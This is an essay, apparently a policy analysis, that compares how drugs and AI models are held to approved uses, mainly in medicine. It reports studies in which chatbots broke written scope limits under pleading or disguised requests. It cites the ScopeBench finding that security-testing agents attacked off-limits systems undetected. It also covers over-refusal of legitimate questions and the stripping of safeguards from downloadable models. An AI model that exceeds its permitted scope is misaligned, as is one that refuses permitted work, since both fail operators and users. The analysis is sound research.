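| Who can block it | A pharmacist or insurer, if the rules require a check | The provider, before each answer | Whoever runs the copy; the developer only before release |
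| Licensed intermediary | Doctor and pharmacist | A clinician in a hospital or surgery; nobody for the public | The same |
| Range of uses | Usually a few diseases | Thousands of tasks | Thousands of tasks, and more after retraining |
| Substitutes | Other drugs, and sometimes unapproved copies | Other chatbots, many of them free | Other downloadable models |
| Who gains from wider use | The manufacturer and often the patient | The provider and the user | The user, and a developer that wants its model widely adopted |

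Companies that host AI systems can see and block unapproved uses more easily than drug makers can. In other ways, AI systems are harder than drugs to hold to approved uses, whether they are hosted or run by users themselves. They have a wider range of possible uses, people can more easily switch to a substitute, and members of the public can use them without going through a professional.

### How people already use AI for medical decisions

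General-purpose chatbots already answer many medical questions, although no regulator has cleared them to do so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A quarter of respondents used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among those who used chatbots at all, half asked about the cause of symptoms (Pew Research Center, 2026).

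Some of these people then see a doctor, who may catch a mistake. In a February and March poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research group, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year, and 58% of those had later followed up with a health professional. About 12% of all adults had therefore asked and not followed up. Many of them may not have needed a doctor, but 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they could not afford to see one. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 14% of recent users said they were unable to pay for a visit. Others are short of time. PBS describes an assistant principal who works up to 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth a day off for an appointment.

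These surveys count people rather than requests, so they can't give a leakage rate comparable to the one in five US prescriptions that are off-label. Someone who asks about a rash once a year and about spreadsheets every day counts as a health user. Companies that host chatbots could calculate the leakage rate from their own records.

Holding AI systems to their approved uses would first require deciding which requests fall outside those uses. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions. But several large technology companies have launched health chatbots and invited users to upload their medical records, according to KFF. Martin and Peile, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the intended use of one of these chatbots, ChatGPT Health,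 includes diagnosis from symptoms. If they are right, a person who asks it about chest pain is using it as intended, and the question is whether the company needed clearance to sell it. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) similarly argues that regulators should treat chatbots that act as therapists as medical devices.

Doctors use AI widely too, though estimates differ. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of doctors used it in practice in 2026, with much of that use on consumer tools. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association figure of 81%, which includes the use of documentation and scheduling software and is up from 38% in 2023. Neither figure shows how many doctors ask a general chatbot for help with a diagnosis, but in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*,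 trainee general practitioners in Germany told interviewers that they used language models to suggest diagnoses they had not considered and to check their own conclusions.

Much less is known about off-label use of AI devices that regulators have cleared. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) identifies the inability to track such use as an obstacle to monitoring medical language models after approval. Regulators depend on clinicians to report problems voluntarily, and clinicians who have used a device off-label may prefer not to. Kim's worry that doctors will treat a stroke alert as a diagnosis therefore remains plausible, but nobody has measured how often they do.

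### Disclaimers and the MHRA workshop

The simplest use limit is a sentence telling people not to rely on the product for medical advice. Chatbots give such warnings unevenly. EMARKETER reports on a study in which warnings fell from 26% of answers to medical questions in 2022 to 1% in 2025. That study did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, which did, found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers. In a test on low back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but in only 28% of answers to questions that included images. Chatbots seem to refer people to a doctor quite reliably, but they often don't state their own limits.

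A disclaimer on every answer might still change little, since doctors often prescribe outside a drug's label. People at a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, on 5 February 2026 also thought disclaimers were not enough. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA explores with companies how to regulate AI medical devices. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which the MHRA published in June 2026, summarises the views of delegates from industry, medicine, academia, regulation and patient groups, and is not MHRA policy. The delegates discussed only products based on language models, and two companies supplied test cases.

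TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and writes clinical notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. The delegates discussed when such software stops documenting a consultation and starts helping with the diagnosis, which would probably move it to a higher class. They also worried that doctors who found the notes accurate would stop checking them, although the intended use depends on that check. As with the stroke alerts, the software would receive the same input and produce the same output while its use changed. A company that hosts a note-taking tool could at least look for signs that doctors have stopped checking, for example by recording how often they edit a note before signing it.

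Numan, an online healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach, Nu. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, which does not need approval as a medical device. A second system, Aegis, monitors Nu's conversations. The company plans to let Nu explain customers' own blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the legal boundary if it used personal medical data to diagnose, manage or treat a condition.

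That boundary can depend on context or a few words. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but delegates thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug. They were also unsure whether a chatbot makes a diagnosis when it tells someone she is anaemic rather than that she has low iron. A filter would have to draw the same distinctions, and it can't be more precise than the rule it enforces.

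The delegates wanted manufacturers to build technical guardrails into their products. For example, a product might answer only questions within a list of permitted uses, or send users to a professional when they enter something high-risk. Manufacturers could switch off diagnostic output in tools not meant for clinical work. Delegates also proposed a system for reporting devices used outside their intended purpose, modelled on the reporting of software security flaws.

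But strict guardrails might drive users away. If a regulated product refuses to answer a patient's question, the patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer it. Workshop delegates therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the easiest substitute, but it would also take advice away from people who use chatbots because they can't afford a doctor. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure how many users would switch. The worry is still reasonable, because many people bought pharmacy-made semaglutide when they could not get the approved product.

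### Whether models obey a written limit

A company can try to keep a model within a limit by giving it written instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how well this worked with GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The instructions allowed it to support a professional's decisions but not to give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

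The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care. They then described one of five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran each scenario five times, so each percentage is based on 25 answers.

Both models stayed within the limit in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were "device-like", meaning that they gave diagnoses or treatment advice specific enough to make the software a medical device. Weissman and colleagues repeated the test with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden answers from FDA guidance, and the overall rates in emergencies were the same. With the examples, the share of device-like answers after the intern's plea fell from 80% to 68% for GPT-4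 and rose from 36% to 76% for Llama-3.

In four of the preventive-care answers, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. A separate filter appears to have checked the text after the model produced it. If so, the filter removed advice that the instructions had failed to prevent.

The test shows that the instructions were weak, but it does not show that the answers were dangerous. A model that tells a bystander to give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction has broken its instructions and may have saved a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which seems too favorable to Llama-3, because the examples they list include aspirin for an opioid overdose. They used FDA guidance from 2022, and the agency has since become more tolerant of software that gives a single recommendation, so a repeat test might count fewer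 answers as device-like.

Both models are now old, a common problem in medical research on AI. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that by mid-2026 the newest model named in a study was on average about 18 months old when the study came out. Only 0.7% of the publications on safety guardrails reported a randomised, controlled or prospective study. Models built for medicine never made up more than 2.6% of the models researchers named in any quarter.

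*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a broader test that included some newer models, gave each model 21 narrow roles, such as scheduling medical appointments or helping a bank's customers. It then asked 3,351 factual questions unrelated to the role, first plainly and then disguised as part of the job. The table shows the English-language results for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Accepted questions within its role | Refused plain questions outside it | Refused disguised questions outside it |
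|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Hosted | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hosted | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | Downloadable | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | Downloadable | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | Downloadable | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The leading hosted models did well, so instructions now work better than the GPT-4 results suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper hosted model, answered most of the plain questions it should have refused, so hosting alone doesn't explain the difference. Models can also refuse too much. Mistral refused nearly every plain question outside its role, but it also refused about a quarter of the legitimate ones.

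Lei and colleagues improved some models by adding a line to each request telling the model to return to its instructions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, with almost no loss of legitimate answers. The same line made another downloadable model, Gemma-3 (27B), refuse most legitimate questions. When Llama-3.3 was playing a human resources assistant, answering one disguised question also lowered its refusal rate for plain ones from 99.6% to 53%.

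These refusal rates still fall short of the best drug controls. US pharmacies dispensed at most 2 of every 10,000 isotretinoin prescriptions without an authorisation. GPT-5 answered about 160 of every 10,000 plain questions outside its role, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10. The comparison is biased against the models in one respect, because the pharmacy figure is a share of all prescriptions, most of which were legitimate, while the models' figures are shares of forbidden questions only.

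In another respect the test was easy, because its forbidden questions came from a general knowledge exam. A bank's assistant should have little trouble recognising a chemistry question. For a regulated product, the harder requests are those close to its permitted use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that should only explain how the software works but is asked about treatment. Treatment advice could breach that limit even if it were correct. A question to Nu about a low iron result would be harder still, since experts disagree about which answers are medical.

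AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also break a limit without leaving a sign in the result. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents that look for security flaws in computer systems. Each agent was first free to attack anything, then repeated the task with some systems off limits. Agents proved that they had broken in by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. Checking only for submitted flags would have missed 331 violations, which happened in attempts where the agent submitted none. Models with very similar skill differed significantly in how well they respected the limit. The researchers treat the scores as provisional because the study was a pilot, but the result suggests that better models will not automatically be better at staying within their permitted use.

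### What the provider can and cannot see

A provider can also put controls outside the model, such as the filter that seems to have withdrawn Llama-3's answers. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that uses activity inside the model to learn what permitted requests look like, then rejects or redirects the rest. It doesn't need examples of forbidden requests, which helps when nobody can list everything a model might do. The filter will still allow some forbidden requests and refuse some permitted ones, and the wrongful refusals may affect some groups of users or topics more than others.

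Developers can also limit the material that a product draws on. In 2025, Prof Valmed, a tool that helps doctors make decisions, became the first language-model product to win European approval as a Class IIb, or moderate-risk, device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* explains that the tool uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published research. A doctor could still apply an answer to a kind of patient that the guideline did not cover.

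Some providers know little about how customers use their models. During the US war with Iran in 2026, the American military used Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision.

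If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic was in much the same position as a drug manufacturer. It knew that a customer had its product but not what the product had contributed to a particular decision, and it relied on a trained professional's judgement. A provider in that position can write a use limit into a contract but can't tell whether the customer keeps to it. The case suggests that hosting a model doesn't always let the provider see fully how it is used, particularly when another company has built the model into a larger system.

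### Models that people can download

A hospital that downloads a model takes over most of the control a provider would have. It can decide who may log in, what instructions the model receives and which requests to record. *OffTopicEval* measures how well a downloaded model follows a limit that its operator wants, so its results don't apply when the operator wants to use the model outside that limit.

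Numerous hospitals in China already use the downloadable model DeepSeek in their clinical work, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. The researchers asked DeepSeek to write medical disinformation with supporting references, and it produced nearly everything they requested. A hosted OpenAI model was not much safer, refusing in only 15 of 50 cases. A hospital could add its own safeguards to either model, but many Chinese hospitals have not even set up the reviews that the law requires for off-label drugs.

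Other operators may want to remove the safeguards. Ong and colleagues point out that third parties can freely modify and retrain open models, and that these are approaching the performance of proprietary models on medical tasks. If the provider of a hosted model refuses a request, a determined user may find a capable substitute that no company monitors.

A developer can also try to leave an ability out before releasing the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind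 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. The company can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

The model probably kept most of its hacking skill because general programming ability is enough for much of hacking. The same difficulty would arise in medicine, since a model that can explain a blood test to a patient has much of the knowledge needed to suggest a diagnosis. Removing training data may work better for specialised knowledge that has few other uses.

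### Who wants the limit to hold

Isotretinoin patients had a strong personal reason to follow the programme's rules. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has no comparable reason to accept a refusal, and the provider wants that person to come back. The incentives around a consumer chatbot therefore look more like those around growth hormone, where both sides gained from a sale outside the limit.

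The incentives can be quite different when a business pays for the system. A bank that runs an assistant for its customers pays for the answers but earns nothing from helping a customer with chemistry homework. It may also be liable for what the assistant tells people, and Lei and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada as a warning. Like an insurer, the bank saves money by refusing requests, so it may also refuse too many.

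A hospital may be sued if it uses a device outside its intended purpose, but it saves staff time when one tool can do several jobs. The workshop delegates hoped that clinicians would act as "smoke detectors" for AI tools, because patients may not notice when a tool operates outside its intended purpose. This safeguard only works if the patient sees a clinician who has not come to rely on the same tool.

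### Which settings resemble ordinary prescribing

A hosted assistant with a narrow role, deployed by a customer who wants to keep it in that role, is the closest match to controlled dispensing. The bank's assistant is an example. The provider or the bank can check every request before the assistant answers, and most forbidden requests look different from permitted ones. A user who is refused can go elsewhere, but the bank's system stays within its tested use. Hosted medical devices can be restricted in the same way when the limit concerns something in the input, such as the patient's age or the body part scanned.

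A limit on how much a doctor relies on the same device's output is harder to enforce, more like a limit on ordinary prescribing. TORTUS can check that it has received a recording of a consultation, but it can't make the doctor read the note carefully. A doctor who asks a general chatbot for possible diagnoses has even more freedom, much like a doctor who prescribes off-label. The chatbot's provider may see the question, but only the doctor knows what happened to the patient. A military officer using a targeting system is in a similar position, except that there is no patient who could later sue.

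Consumer chatbots have weaker controls than ordinary prescribing. Someone who wants a prescription drug for an unapproved use normally has to persuade a doctor first, whereas anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to interpret a blood test. A provider could make its service more like controlled dispensing by refusing such requests. But users could switch to a competitor within seconds unless the same rule applied to every major provider.

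How well a downloaded model can be held to its approved uses depends on who runs it. A hospital that limits access and keeps records can control the model's use much as a hospital pharmacy controls drugs, if it wants to enforce the limit. No one controls use in this way on a private computer. A growth hormone user has to find a seller for each new supply, and the police may also find that seller, whereas a person who has downloaded a model can keep using it for any purpose without asking anyone again.
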